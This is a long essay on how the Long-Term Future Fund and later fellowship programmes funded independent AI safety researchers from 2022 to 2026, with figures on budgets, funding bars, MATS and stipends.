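After FTX collapsed in November 2022, some Future Fund grantees were left without money and others feared having to repay what they had received, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Organizations that had relied on FTX began looking for other donors. The LTFF had not depended on the Future Fund for its budget, but it now had to compete with those organizations for donations while more people were applying to it.

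Donations to the LTFF were also weak. In an appeal that August, Linch (2023) blamed much of this on the FTX crash and the funding gaps it had left elsewhere, and suspected that falling technology shares and cryptocurrency prices had hurt some regular donors. The fund had already paid out more in 2022 than the $7.4 million it took in. Applications kept coming, many from graduates of the SERI MATS mentoring programme who wanted to continue their research.

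In the summer of 2023, EA Funds announced that a matching arrangement would replace Open Philanthropy's fixed grant. For six months, Open Philanthropy would give the LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Bergal, who worked for both funders, would step down as the LTFF's chair.

Both sides wanted more separation. EA Funds wanted to be a more independent funder, so that a small project could disagree with Open Philanthropy with less worry about its funding. Open Philanthropy wanted to reduce the risk that one organization's mistakes would damage the other's reputation. Under the old arrangement, a donation from someone else also might not have increased the LTFF's budget at all, because Open Philanthropy might have reduced its own contribution by the same amount.

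These reasons were unrelated to the quality of independent researchers. But matching made the LTFF's income less predictable, because the fund now lost three dollars for every dollar that other donors did not give.

In the appeal, Linch set out how much the fund needed for the next six months.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grants, at $1 million a month | $6.0 million |
| Share of EA Funds' running costs | $0.2 million |
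| **Total wanted** | **$6.2 million** |
| Donations expected from past trends | $0.7 million |
| Open Philanthropy's match on those donations | $1.4 million |
| **Total expected** | **$2.1 million** |
| **Missing** | **$4.1 million** |

Donors needed to give about $2 million more than usual to close this gap. That was more than a third of it, because Open Philanthropy would match only the first $1.75 million in donations. The $0.7 million the fund already expected would use up part of that, leaving $1.05 million to be matched. If donors gave that much, Open Philanthropy would add $2.1 million, for a total of $3.15 million. Donors alone would have to cover the remaining $0.95 million.

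Bergal had estimated the target of $1 million a month from the bar for grants that the fund set after FTX collapsed, taking into account how short of money the whole field was. So even if the appeal succeeded, getting a grant from the fund would still have been harder than in early 2022.

By September 13 the appeal had raised about $1.1 million for the fund, and matching brought the total to $3.3 million. The fund could then spend about $550,000 a month, a little over half of what it wanted. Linch no longer considered it very short of money for that period, but said it could still make good use of more. EA Funds (2023) reported on December 21 that donors had filled the whole match, so they and Open Philanthropy had together provided at least $5.25 million.

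### Why not pay people three months at a time?

The appeal led to an argument about how the fund should pay researchers. Parikh guessed that $100 in August was as useful to the LTFF as $140 would be three months later, because the fund had so many good applicants and expected more donations at the end of the year. One reader suggested that, since most of the grants were stipends for 6 to 12 months, the fund could pay half immediately and the rest when the money came in. The reader would rather support 14 researchers in this awkward way than 10 who had all their money in advance.

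A fund manager replied that being an independent researcher on a 12-month grant was "already quite rough". If grants lasted only three months, the manager said, some people would leave for universities or companies, and many of those who stayed would spend much of their time looking for jobs. Project leaders would struggle to hire anyone for such a short period, and the fund might be unable to support a graduate student for part of a term. The manager also wasn't sure that Parikh's figure was right.

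The reader may still have been right about some grants. If someone plans four months of study anyway, waiting for half of the money is inconvenient but probably bearable. But independent researchers are badly placed to deal with a funder's cash problems, because an organization can usually pay its staff from savings for a few months, whereas someone living on a single grant may have to find another job.

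Slow decisions caused similar trouble. In September, Linch estimated that the median wait was a month and the average about two months. The funding shortage probably lengthened the waits, because the fund was holding some applications while it waited for donations and trying to interest other funders in them. One manager also thought decisions near the bar took longer because the projects being rejected were better than before.

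### The bar rises from 2.0 to 2.9

The Long-Term Future Fund raised its funding bar twice in less than a year. In August 2023 it estimated how much money it would need to fund every application that passed each bar, based on applications from the previous six months.

| Period | Bar | Budget needed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 2022 | 2.0 | $7.5 million |
| November 2022 to July 2023 | 2.5 | $5 million |
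| August 2023 | 2.9 | Between $1 million and $5 million |

Before November 2022 the LTFF had never spent $7.5 million in six months, even with its bar at 2.0, because too few applications were good enough to pass. By 2023 it was receiving more applications, and its managers thought their quality had improved, so keeping the old bar would have cost more than ever. The LTFF would have had to raise the bar somewhat even if donations had held steady.

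If the bar had been 2.5 throughout 2022, the fund would have turned down 28% of the grants it made earlier that year. Bergal and colleagues note that this figure assumes managers scored consistently over time. The assumption is fairly safe here because grants that scored between 2.0 and 2.5 had been close to the old bar, where managers took more care.

In July 2023 the fund also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had passed its bar. Of every 100 grants that would have passed in early 2022, about 72 would have passed the bar of 2.5, and about 43 would have gone ahead without delay. The hold was probably the same measure as the new bar of 2.9, since Linch said in September that the fund was holding applications that fell between its old bar and its current one. Bergal expected the fund to make several of the delayed grants after the appeal ended.

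The LTFF had never planned to keep its bar at 2.9. In 2021 and 2022 it had tried to set its bar at roughly the same level as Open Philanthropy's. Linch thought the two bars had moved well apart after June 2023 because the LTFF was short of cash, and hoped they would match again by about October. Managers expected the LTFF's bar to fall as soon as donations arrived, which they would have had no reason to expect if they had simply lost faith in independent research.

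The LTFF managers' comments also suggest that they still thought well of their applicants. Lawrence Chan, a new guest manager, reviewed a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and half of them, much more than the LTFF could afford. Habryka thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Both comments appeared in a request for donations, but in the same request Habryka said he had reservations about the LTFF and wasn't sure it could make good use of more than about $2 million.

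The managers decided to reserve nearly all of their limited money for alignment, and one of them recalled that nobody had objected. The shortfall therefore affected alignment researchers less than people who wanted grants for other subjects, such as preventing pandemics.

### Who could still get a grant

The fund sorted its invented example grants by how large a budget it would need to fund them. To create the examples, Parikh ranked real applications by score, he and Linch picked some at random from each group, and Linch changed and combined them to hide the applicants' identities. The AI research examples below come from different budget levels.

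| Budget for six months | Applicant and project | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Highly recommended theoretical computer scientist, independently looking for new ways that advanced models fail | $55,000 |
| $1 million | Researcher with a machine learning doctorate, developing a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 |
| $5 million | Recent master's graduate, working with a senior researcher on safety tests | $75,000 |
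| $7.5 million | Computer scientist whose earlier upskilling grant had produced little, now moving to more theoretical research | $85,000 |
| $10 million | Junior software engineer, continuing alignment research at a notable institution | $40,000 |

The theorist would have received more than half of the fund's last $100,000 despite working alone for a year. The junior engineer already had a place at a respected institution, but the LTFF would have funded that application only if it had set its bar lower than it ever had. If the managers had mainly objected to independent work, they would probably have ranked the engineer above the theorist.

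The theorist also had a doctorate and strong recommendations, and lived somewhere cheap. A year of the theorist's work cost less than half as much as a year of the interpretability researcher's. Managers considered cost when scoring applications, so living somewhere cheap helped applicants more as the bar rose.

Linch described another sort of applicant in more detail because so many were close to the bar. This applicant was about to graduate from a leading university, or had just graduated, and wanted to do independent research or something similar. They had perhaps belonged to a reading group on catastrophic risks and seemed more capable than average, but not exceptional. The managers didn't find the proposal especially convincing. Linch thought the typical application of this kind would have narrowly passed at a bar of 2.0, fallen slightly short at 2.5 and had little chance at 2.9.

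Some of these applicants had mentors, whose enthusiasm could help but wasn't enough if the fund's managers disagreed. In one of Linch's examples, a fairly prominent researcher was excited about the student's project, but the managers and some of the fund's advisers weren't. More dedication, a stronger record or signs of exceptional talent would have improved the student's chances.

This was a large change from 2020, when a manager argued for a lower bar for newcomers. In September 2023 another manager explained that the value of a grant to a newcomer still came mostly from the chance that the person would turn out to be surprisingly good. The argument for funding newcomers hadn't changed, but the fund could no longer afford to do it as often.

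By November 2023 the LTFF had a better idea of how much it could spend, and it published a second list, this time of disguised applications it had narrowly rejected. Some of these people already had a record in alignment:

- One wanted $130,000 for a year of independent research on the theory of how models learn. This applicant had written several well-received posts and lived somewhere expensive.
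- Another wanted $50,000 to spend nine months building lie detectors for language models. An earlier LTFF grant had gone fairly well, but its results weren't among the top 5% from the previous year's grantees.
- A software engineer with seven years' experience wanted $50,000 for six months to move into AI safety, which was half of their previous salary.
- A doctoral student wanted $100,000 to finish a degree while moving from their original topic to alignment.

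The fund rejected the lie-detector researcher's application even though it had funded them before and was fairly pleased with the result. Good results from a first grant might no longer be enough to get a second.

The fund often offered applicants less than they had asked for, which could make a borderline grant worth funding. But a researcher whose request already assumed a 30% pay cut might not accept losing another 20%. Parikh was also considering investigating whether the LTFF should give more money to established organizations, partly because assessing them takes much less work per dollar. As at Open Philanthropy, the fund might have moved money away from individuals to save staff time, even if nobody thought less of them.

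### Independent or unproven?

The higher bar mostly hurt people without a strong record, whether or not they worked independently. For example, the bar had already risen to 2.5 when the LTFF gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 in February 2023 for six months of research on how one kind of AI model decides what to do. Thomas Larsen, the manager who explained the grant, thought working at an organization was generally more productive than independent research, and encouraged Bloom to apply for jobs. But those jobs were very competitive, and Bloom already had some promising results. Larsen thought it would be great to pay him to work independently if no organization hired him.

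Larsen's preference for organizations was much like Gleave's in 2020. It came before the shortage and didn't prevent the grant. But such a preference could decide many more cases when the bar is higher. A manager who thinks independence makes someone slightly less productive might still give them a 2.6, which was comfortably above the bar in early 2022 but below it by August 2023.

The distinction between independent and unproven is also less clear in practice. Independent researchers have no employer to vouch for them, so they have to prove themselves through public results, which newcomers haven't had time to produce. A rule that treats everyone with a weak record alike can therefore still exclude more independent researchers, even if no manager intends it.

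In its list of reasons not to donate, the LTFF warned that small grants subsidize a community of people who live by applying for them, some of whom might do more good in an ordinary job in technology, policy or a university. It called this a structural problem that it didn't expect to solve. But donors had been hearing similar worries since 2020, and the fund was asking them for more money to continue making these grants.

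Some of its independent researchers were also doing well. Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham worked on sparse autoencoders, a way to break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The next payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), described work on this method by independent researchers and by Anthropic as some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed about the independent work, and thought Anthropic's version was much more valuable because it gave others enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but didn't have the technical expertise to settle it.

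### The bar after the shortage

The bar peaked around September 2023 and then fell as donations arrived. By June 2024 it was back to roughly its early 2023 level, which would be about 2.5. Zhang and colleagues told donors that the applications on the November list would now narrowly pass. The fund did not lower the bar back to 2.0, and Zhang expected it to depend more on individual donations than it had before 2023.

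The payout figures show how the fund made its savings.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid per month | 20 | 13 |
| Money paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Share of applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

Habryka had wondered whether the fund should respond to the crisis by paying people less. An applicant's chance of success had roughly halved, but the average grant hardly changed, so the fund seems to have paid for fewer projects instead of cutting stipends across the board. The averages are only a rough guide, because the mix of projects may also have changed.

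The managers also became stricter about some interpretability research after other funders and employers took more interest in it. Independent researchers in that area could face a higher bar, partly because earlier grantees had done well.

In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary* described another set of applications close to the bar. One researcher wanted $60,000 for six months of independent work on whether language models can tell when they are being tested and might behave deceptively. This person had published at major machine learning venues and expanded a technical volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. The list also included a $175,000 request for three years of doctoral work on predicting how AI systems will behave, so university backing didn't put applicants safely above the bar either.

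## Late 2023 to 2024: the case for mentors and organizations, and the case for independence

In June 2022 the LTFF gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, then an eight-week mentoring programme. Bergal and colleagues listed the grant among the fund's highlights. By the summer of 2024 the programme, renamed MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), had 90 participants in a single cohort and lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension.

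More than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually went on to ask the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for more research, according to the fund's December 2024 fundraising essay, and many or most of them had competitive applications. In a cohort of 90, that is at least 60 people. The fund had recently been making about 13 grants a month, so one cohort could have used up more than four months of grants. By then, much of what the fund's managers thought about new independent researchers reflected what they thought about MATS graduates.

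MATS also raised money from smaller donors. Ryan Kidd, one of its directors, reported that donations through Manifund had paid for 8.5 extra places in the winter of 2023–24, at $22,400 each, or $2,240 a week for ten weeks. The LTFF's typical stipend was about $100,000 a year, or roughly $1,920 a week, so a mentor, colleagues and a curriculum seem to have cost only about a sixth more than a stipend alone.

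The comparison slightly favours MATS, because the cost of extra places may not include fixed costs that other donors had already covered. MATS also paid its participants less than the LTFF paid a typical grantee. *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* records two cuts in the hourly stipend, from $50 to $40 before the summer 2023 programme and then to $30 before the winter one. Kidd made the second cut after a survey in which 85% of alumni said they would accept $30. At that rate, a 40-hour week paid $1,200, a little over half the weekly cost of a place.

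### What finishing MATS told a fund manager

In 2019, Habryka did not have time to check strangers properly. MATS later did some of that checking for the fund. It accepted about 15% of applicants, according to Kidd, and a mentor then watched each participant do research for weeks. Someone with no contacts in the field could finish the program with a referee whom fund managers already knew.

To see how much this could help, suppose that 100 people want to do independent research and 20 of them would do it well. If a training programme takes 15 of those 20 and 20 of the other 80, about 43% of its participants would do it well, compared with 20% of the original group.

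| | Would do well | Would not | Share who would do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the programme | 15 | 20 | 43% |
| Never got in | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| Everyone | 20 | 80 | 20% |

In the example, a manager who knows only that an applicant finished the programme should raise their estimate of the chance that the applicant is a good researcher from 20% to 43%, even though nobody learned anything there. But a fund that supported only graduates would miss a quarter of the good researchers. Kidd thought that many of the people MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety, who couldn't find anything better to do. He considered independent research a worse option for them.

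Mentors teach people things, so a graduate's record reflects both selection and training. Which one it was matters little to a manager choosing between two applicants, but it should matter a lot to a donor choosing between paying for MATS places and paying for stipends. If MATS mostly picks people who were already good, the donor could in principle find them some other way and pay them directly.

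Doing well during ten weeks with a mentor is also weak evidence that someone can work without one. Kidd acknowledged on Manifund that MATS chose participants to suit established mentors, not for their own research ideas. The program mostly taught scientific skills rather than how to find a neglected problem, so a graduate might be an excellent collaborator but not know what to do next when working alone.

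LTFF managers seem to have noticed this gap. In 2023 they gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 for tuition during a master's degree at Stanford, where he had started an AI alignment group. According to Zhang and colleagues, the managers compared him with MATS graduates who were close to the funding bar. They thought he was better than the median graduate at finding strategic directions for himself and staying motivated. They also thought a master's degree had fewer personal downsides than independent research, since a university gives students more social support and mental health protection. However, he might get less mentoring on alignment than someone continuing at MATS.

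Some managers were sceptical of the technical research Mukobi proposed, but didn't think this mattered much for a grant meant to build his skills. He produced several publications, got into four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to, and finished the grant work three months early, so he didn't need all the money. This was a good result for a grant to an individual, but it hardly supports the case for working independently.

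One former MATS participant, who had benefited from early-career funding, recalled that many in the same cohort had received grants to continue their research and that relatively little seemed to have come of them. This person favoured raising the bar for such grants over ending them. This is one person's impression, and it leaves out anyone whose grant led to a job instead of a paper.

### Hobbhahn's case for more organizations

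Marius Hobbhahn did independent safety research before founding Apollo Research, a safety organization, in 2023. That September, in *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he called independent research "a band-aid to a much bigger problem". He thought it suited a small number of people for a short time.

His main objection was that almost nobody with a family or an established career would take the risk. In his experience, women were also less willing than men, though he had only anecdotes for this. He knew of people with strong machine learning backgrounds at technology companies who would leave for a job at a safety organization but not for a grant. If he was right, some of the best candidates might never apply to the LTFF, however well it judged the applications it received.

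Hobbhahn also thought most people were happier and more productive in a team. This was close to Gleave's view in 2020, but Hobbhahn didn't expect existing organizations to grow fast enough to hire the people grants were supporting. In a section he labelled speculative, he compared alignment with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which he put at 130,000 and 400,000 people. He assumed 100 to 500 people were working full-time on alignment, so the field would have to grow roughly a thousandfold to match them.

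Spread over about 15 years, that means growing tenfold every five years. Hobbhahn expected powerful AI sooner and preferred tenfold growth every two years, which means more than tripling every year. An organization growing 30% a year, the top of Gleave's range, takes almost nine years to grow tenfold, and one growing 10% a year, the bottom, takes 24. The historical comparisons are loose, and most people on those projects weren't researchers, but even a target a tenth as large would take many years to reach at the growth rates in Gleave's range.

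Hobbhahn guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher one was for those who could do so within half a year if they had decent mentors, whom the field lacked. He based this on Apollo's own hiring round and on people he had seen other organizations and training programmes reject, but said he had no solid method and couldn't share the details.

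He thought fairly junior people could help fill the shortage of mentors, particularly if they had managed people elsewhere or had good research intuitions. Many capable mentors worked at big AI companies and had little reason to leave. New organizations would give other people a chance to learn by mentoring. He thought a new group without its own research programme could spend its first year replicating or extending someone else's work. Gleave, who compared research training to an apprenticeship, had been more cautious about this.

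Some people told Hobbhahn that the best researchers would get jobs anyway and that nobody else would matter much. He replied that it was hard to predict who the best would be, and that even they would achieve more with a team around them. He was applying to groups nearly the same argument that the LTFF used for making many small grants.

He wanted funders to offer a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for groups of up to five people to do research for about a year, or $500,000 to $1.5 million for a full group. He thought little would be lost if a group failed, since most of its members would otherwise be unable to contribute and could look for another safety job if it closed. That is a fair point about the researchers' time, but funders could have spent the money on other work, and one such group could have used up everything the LTFF had left in July 2023.

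Open Philanthropy had more money, but Cotra replied in a comment on the essay that it held new organizations to a higher bar. Hobbhahn had anticipated some of this caution. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a large early grant, and OpenAI had become a leading developer of the technology that safety researchers worried about. Redwood Research had tried to grow quickly and then shrunk. Hobbhahn still thought Redwood had been a mostly successful experiment because it had trained many talented people.

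Hobbhahn still saw a use for independent funding. He suggested that two to five people could work together for half a year on their own grants, see whether they got along and had a good idea, and then either start an organization or disband. Grants to individuals would then help create employers, and Gleave had also hoped that some grantees would create them.

### Should funders pay newcomers for years?

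MATS interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders. Funders of independent researchers told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few established research directions and fewer speculative new ones. Their concern went beyond the usual worry about researchers working alone to what those researchers chose to study. MATS had promised anonymity, so it isn't clear which funders these were.

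Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had vouched for one of the LTFF's "deconfusion" grantees in 2019, thought this was a serious mistake. He doubted that the popular research directions would solve alignment, because he thought researchers were studying whatever was easiest. He wanted funders to put far more money into talented newcomers who would tackle the central problems from scratch, even at the expense of existing work.

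He gave the example of a bright young person who wants to think about alignment for three years and asks for one year's salary, with a review before any renewal. He assumed this person would struggle to get funding. In his account, funders' sense of what is important comes from thousands of small conversations in which people treat some kinds of work as serious and others as not. Newcomers pick up the same message and don't try, so funders can truthfully say they see few good applicants of this sort.

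Kidd, who also gave away money as a Manifund regrantor, answered that this sounded a lot like a doctorate, since a student usually has several years of funding and, with a relaxed supervisor, can work on almost anything. He offered to consider applications from people who wanted to do exploratory doctorates in AI safety.

Benson-Tilsen thought that would work only for students who didn't care what anyone around them thought, including their supervisor. Professors also have a financial reason to say they support exploratory work. He knew roughly a dozen of the professors on one public list of academics interested in AI risk, and guessed that "maybe 1.5ish" of them would happily supervise such work. He also objected to a fellowship that asked applicants for a technical specification of their research, because nobody can write one for an idea they haven't had yet. Another commenter agreed with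 him that a doctorate could make sense for someone who needed a stable income, but thought it was a very strange thing for a funder to pay for if the aim was new approaches.

Kidd remained unsure about giving talented young researchers one- to three-year stipends with no questions asked, even if he had much more money and every other need in the field were met. He worried that they might lack mentors, useful feedback, practical support and, for some projects, access to the most advanced AI models.

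The two were partly talking about different grants. Benson-Tilsen's example included a review after a year, and the LTFF already made 12-month grants. He wanted funders to judge the first year differently. In his view, someone who had published nothing but had learned why three promising ideas fail might deserve a second year, though that person would probably look unproductive to a manager comparing applications.

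The disagreement about feedback was harder to resolve. A mentor can keep a newcomer from spending a year on an idea that was refuted long ago, but can also talk them out of an idea that merely looks odd. Benson-Tilsen considered losing odd ideas the worse danger because he thought the experts didn't know how to solve the alignment problem. Kidd valued mentors and criticism from peers very highly. Neither had data comparing the results of similar people with and without mentors.

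The closest thing to a test was Refine, a programme that had tried to help people develop new approaches to alignment. Its organizer was disappointed with it, but the commenter who had agreed with Benson-Tilsen thought it had done better than the organizer believed and had been much too short. Kidd said he would consider funding a new version, and Benson-Tilsen offered to help design one, though they agreed less about what it would show.

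Kidd accepted part of the complaint. He wrote in a separate comment that Benson-Tilsen had made a good point, and that researchers shouldn't feel pushed into highly competitive LTFF applications so early in their careers. He wanted some MATS participants to have one or two years to explore "without 6-month grant timelines looming over them". On Manifund, he wrote that people who might open up new research directions should ideally train for 12 to 24 months, far longer than MATS lasted.

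When he funded exploratory research, though, he chose an organization, granting $25,000 to PIBBSS, which helped experienced academics from other fields develop new approaches to AI safety. He thought large funders had moved towards applied work and that somebody should still support "weird ideas". But he didn't know how to judge such research himself, so he preferred to rely on people who did. A funder who can't judge the research has trouble supporting an unusual individual directly, even if the funder values independence.

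### What independent researchers had produced

The LTFF's best recent argument for its independent researchers came from interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that learns to represent a language model's internal activity as a mixture of a few active features out of many possible ones. Researchers look at which texts activate each feature and often find that it corresponds to a recognizable idea.

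One of Logan Smith's six-month grants was listed as funding for tools that used language models to help alignment researchers get feedback and write. Applicants usually supplied their own descriptions when they applied, but the work that Zhang and colleagues praised was on sparse autoencoders. A grant to a person allows such a change of plan more easily than a contract for a particular result does. That flexibility was much of what Hubinger had wanted for proven researchers.

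Zhang noted that Anthropic later published quite similar research, which caused great excitement. Zhang believed that Anthropic then hired some of the LTFF's independent researchers to continue their work. The senior researcher who thought Anthropic's version much more valuable pointed out that the two sets of results came out at around the same time.

If the critic was right, the independent work may have changed the field's direction very little, because Anthropic's paper would have persuaded people anyway. But the work was still useful as training. Grants supported people temporarily while they learned a method that an AI company wanted, and the company then hired them. For Gleave's argument, this is an excellent example of a bridge grant. It provides little evidence for his other claim, that the same people would have been more productive in an organization from the start, though the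 critic's comparison slightly favours him.

Some of the other successful grants were much smaller. The LTFF gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for his first technical safety project. He tested whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. An expert evaluated models that had learned only from someone without the expertise to judge their answers. Clymer and his co-authors found that reward models, which score answers during training, didn't naturally learn to judge whether an answer followed the instructions, and tended to favour answers that sounded like typical internet text. He published the paper and a benchmark that others could use. Few organizations could have approved so small a grant without spending more than $1,500 to administer it.

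Another grant shows how independence can add expense. Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid had already helped write up research on steering language models as LessWrong posts. The LTFF then paid $40,000 for them to work with outside writers to turn it into an academic paper. Managers hoped that criticism from academics would make alignment research more rigorous, and that hired writers could become a cheap way to publish without taking up senior researchers' time. A university group would normally have written for a journal or conference from the start, though LessWrong readers got the results sooner this way.

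The fund also kept paying Robert Miles, whose videos it had supported since 2019. His new grant of $121,575 included a $71,000 stipend and about $50,000 for contractors and other expenses. Managers were consistently happy with his work, although he had gone about a year without a new video before releasing a long one. They thought his other projects had achieved less than the videos, but the manager in charge of the grant still considered those projects much better than the weakest work the fund was paying for. Miles isn't a researcher, but he is one of the clearest cases of the LTFF supporting an independent career for years because it liked the results.

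### Ten years of work for $1 million

By the end of 2024 the LTFF was defending grants to individuals while conceding much of the case for organizations. In its fundraising essay, the fund admitted that the experience of being a grantee "can often be quite poor" and said that mentors and an organizational structure probably added a lot of value for trainees. It welcomed MATS, BlueDot Impact's courses, and the growing willingness of companies, universities and governments to hire junior researchers, because they reduced the need for its own training grants.

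The fund therefore planned to support fewer people at the start of their careers. It wanted to shift its funding toward successful professionals who were changing fields and people who had already trained and could do useful research straight away. MATS graduates were its main example of the second group. According to the essay, such people might do better work at an organization, but it was still worth paying them while they built up a record and applied for jobs.

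This argument is more modest than Habryka's in 2020. It holds even if Gleave was right about productivity, as long as good people are waiting for jobs. It also implies that the fund should make fewer of these grants as jobs become easier to find.

The essay estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten person-years of work at the fund's typical stipends. Split evenly between the two groups, the money could support 5 to 10 people in training or changing careers and 2 to 5 full-time independent researchers. That is $50,000 to $100,000 for each trainee or career changer and $100,000 to $250,000 for each independent researcher.

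| Use of $1 million | Price | Amount it buys |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF stipends | $100,000 per person per year | 10 person-years |
| Three-year stipends at the same rate | $300,000 per person | 3 people, with $100,000 left over |
| Average LTFF grants | $38,000 | 26 grants |
| Extra MATS places | $22,400 for ten weeks | 44 places |
| Hobbhahn's starter package for five people | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Two groups at the lowest price, less than one at the highest |

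The 44 MATS places provide about eight and a half person-years, nearly as many as the stipends buy. The table also shows why patient funding of the kind Benson-Tilsen wanted is hard for a small fund. Supporting three newcomers for three years would use up nearly the whole million, so the managers would have to be very confident in their choices.

The fund's figure shows what its work costs but doesn't establish that the work is worth the price. The essay acknowledged that the same money could deliver 200,000 to 250,000 bednets, and that a complete case would need a proper cost-effectiveness analysis.

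Apart from the shortage of jobs, the fund supported independent research because it wanted to pay some experts who were free to disagree with AI companies. These companies employed a large share of technical safety researchers and had a lot of influence over how people discussed the risks. Someone who hopes to work for a company may hesitate to criticize it. The fund also thought that most other big funders had real or apparent conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies or friendships with their leaders.

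This supports independence from AI companies, which a university or nonprofit can also provide. It is also in tension with the fund's other argument. If a grant is meant to support someone until they find a job, and the most attractive jobs are at AI companies, the grantee has the reason to keep quiet that worried the fund. Under the bridge argument, the researchers whom Anthropic hired were successes, but their hiring also left fewer independent critics. A fund that wanted lasting critics would have to pay some people enough to live on for much longer than six months.

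One reader, who called the LTFF their default choice for donations, asked whether it should leave career grants to Open Philanthropy and concentrate on projects that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund. The essay had already said that other organizations would be welcome to take over much of the LTFF's work. But its author remembered serious talk in January 2022 of closing the fund and letting a replacement handle small grants. Nearly three years later, many of the proposed replacements still hadn't appeared, and others had closed quickly or done less than planned.

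## 2025 to 2026: support through fellowships and host institutions

In 2025 and 2026, much of the new support for people without research jobs came through fellowships, which last a fixed number of months and combine a stipend with a mentor, colleagues and often money for computing. AI companies ran some of them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned a pilot for 10 to 15 people when it announced its fellows programme. By late 2026, more than 200 people had taken part.

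### What the programmes offered

Anthropic's first fellows were to work full-time for six months without officially becoming employees. The company later shortened the fellowship to four months. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered a stipend of $3,850 a week, a computing budget of about $15,000 a month, and a place in a shared office in Berkeley or London. Applicants didn't need a doctorate, published papers or prior machine learning experience. Anthropic's researchers pitched project ideas to the fellows, who chose one and shaped it with their mentor. Fellows mostly used tools available to outsiders, such as open-source models, and aimed to produce something public, usually a paper.

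Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, runs a five-month fellowship called Astra. Its *Astra Fellowship* page lists a stipend of $8,400 a month and says fellows doing experiments can spend about $15,000 a month on computing. The round described in Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and its fellows meet a senior mentor and a separate research manager every week. *Astra Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) was advertising another round by September 2026.

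Five of Astra's eleven mentors for experimental work came from Redwood Research. In its strategy and governance stream, 13 of the 34 mentors worked at Coefficient Giving, including Asya Bergal, who had chaired the LTFF. Thomas Larsen, who had explained Joseph Bloom's grant as an LTFF manager in 2023, was also a mentor in that stream. Both were offering to supervise people after previously deciding which individuals should get money to work alone.

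OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, in April. It runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows get a mentor at the company, a monthly stipend and credits for using OpenAI's models, though the announcement doesn't include amounts. They can work remotely or from Constellation's offices.

The three fellowships are connected. OpenAI and Anthropic run theirs in collaboration with Constellation, in Berkeley, and three of Astra's eleven experimental mentors took part through their own company's programme. Someone who got on badly with Constellation would therefore have had fewer alternatives than three separate programmes would offer, though this doesn't mean that Constellation chose the companies' fellows.

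The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, offered funding closer to an ordinary research grant. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, with money from governments, charities and companies, to fund projects costing between £50,000 and £1 million. Each project could have a "research sponsor", an expert at the institute who would help improve the proposal and discuss the work as it progressed.

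| Programme | Length | Pay | Computing | Mentor | Intake | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month | Anthropic researcher | More than 200 since early 2025 | The fellow |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | Stipend, amount not in the announcement | Credits, amount not in the announcement | OpenAI researcher | Not in the announcement | The fellow |
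| Astra, experimental stream | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Up to $15,000 a month | Senior researcher, plus a research manager | Not in the call | The fellow |
| Alignment Project | 4 to 24 months | Salaries within a grant of £50,000 to £1 million | Cloud computing and model credits | Research sponsor | 60 projects | A host institution |
| LTFF stipend | Often 6 to 12 months | About $100,000 a year | Only if the grant included it | None | About 13 grants a month in 2023–24 | The researcher |

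Astra's stipend was almost the same as the Long-Term Future Fund's typical rate of about $8,300 a month. Anthropic paid its fellows twice that, roughly $16,700 a month. The gap in computing funds was much wider, as one month of an Anthropic fellow's computing allowance would have covered ten grants the size of the $1,500 one Joshua Clymer used for his first safety project.

On the 2026 terms, an Anthropic fellow would cost about $67,000 in stipend and $60,000 in computing over four months, not counting the mentor's time. Two hundred fellows would cost around $25 million, while the LTFF granted just under $35 million in its whole history. Anthropic's actual spending was probably different, since it changed the terms between cohorts. But a single company was now supporting people on roughly the scale of the fund that had specialized in doing so.

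LTFF grants came with fewer conditions than these fellowships. Grantees could choose their research question, live somewhere cheap and apply again when the grant ended, while Astra fellows normally had to spend the fellowship in Berkeley. An average LTFF grant of $38,000 would have lasted four and a half months at the fund's typical rate, about as long as one of these fellowships.

### What became of the fellows

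Anthropic reported in late 2026 that over 65% of its fellows had published work from the fellowship. Earlier that year, when advertising the May and July cohorts, it had said that over 80% of previous fellows produced papers. The programme had grown quickly, so the lower figure may include fellows who had not yet had time to publish, or Anthropic may have counted differently.

More than 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic full-time, and the company said it had helped many others find safety jobs elsewhere. Constellation reported that over 80% of Astra's first cohort were working full-time in AI safety. Aryan Bhatt, for example, went from Astra to Redwood Research, where he now runs a team, and has returned to Astra as a mentor. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra and later co-founded the AI Futures Project. The scenario they started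 there became *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how powerful AI might arrive.

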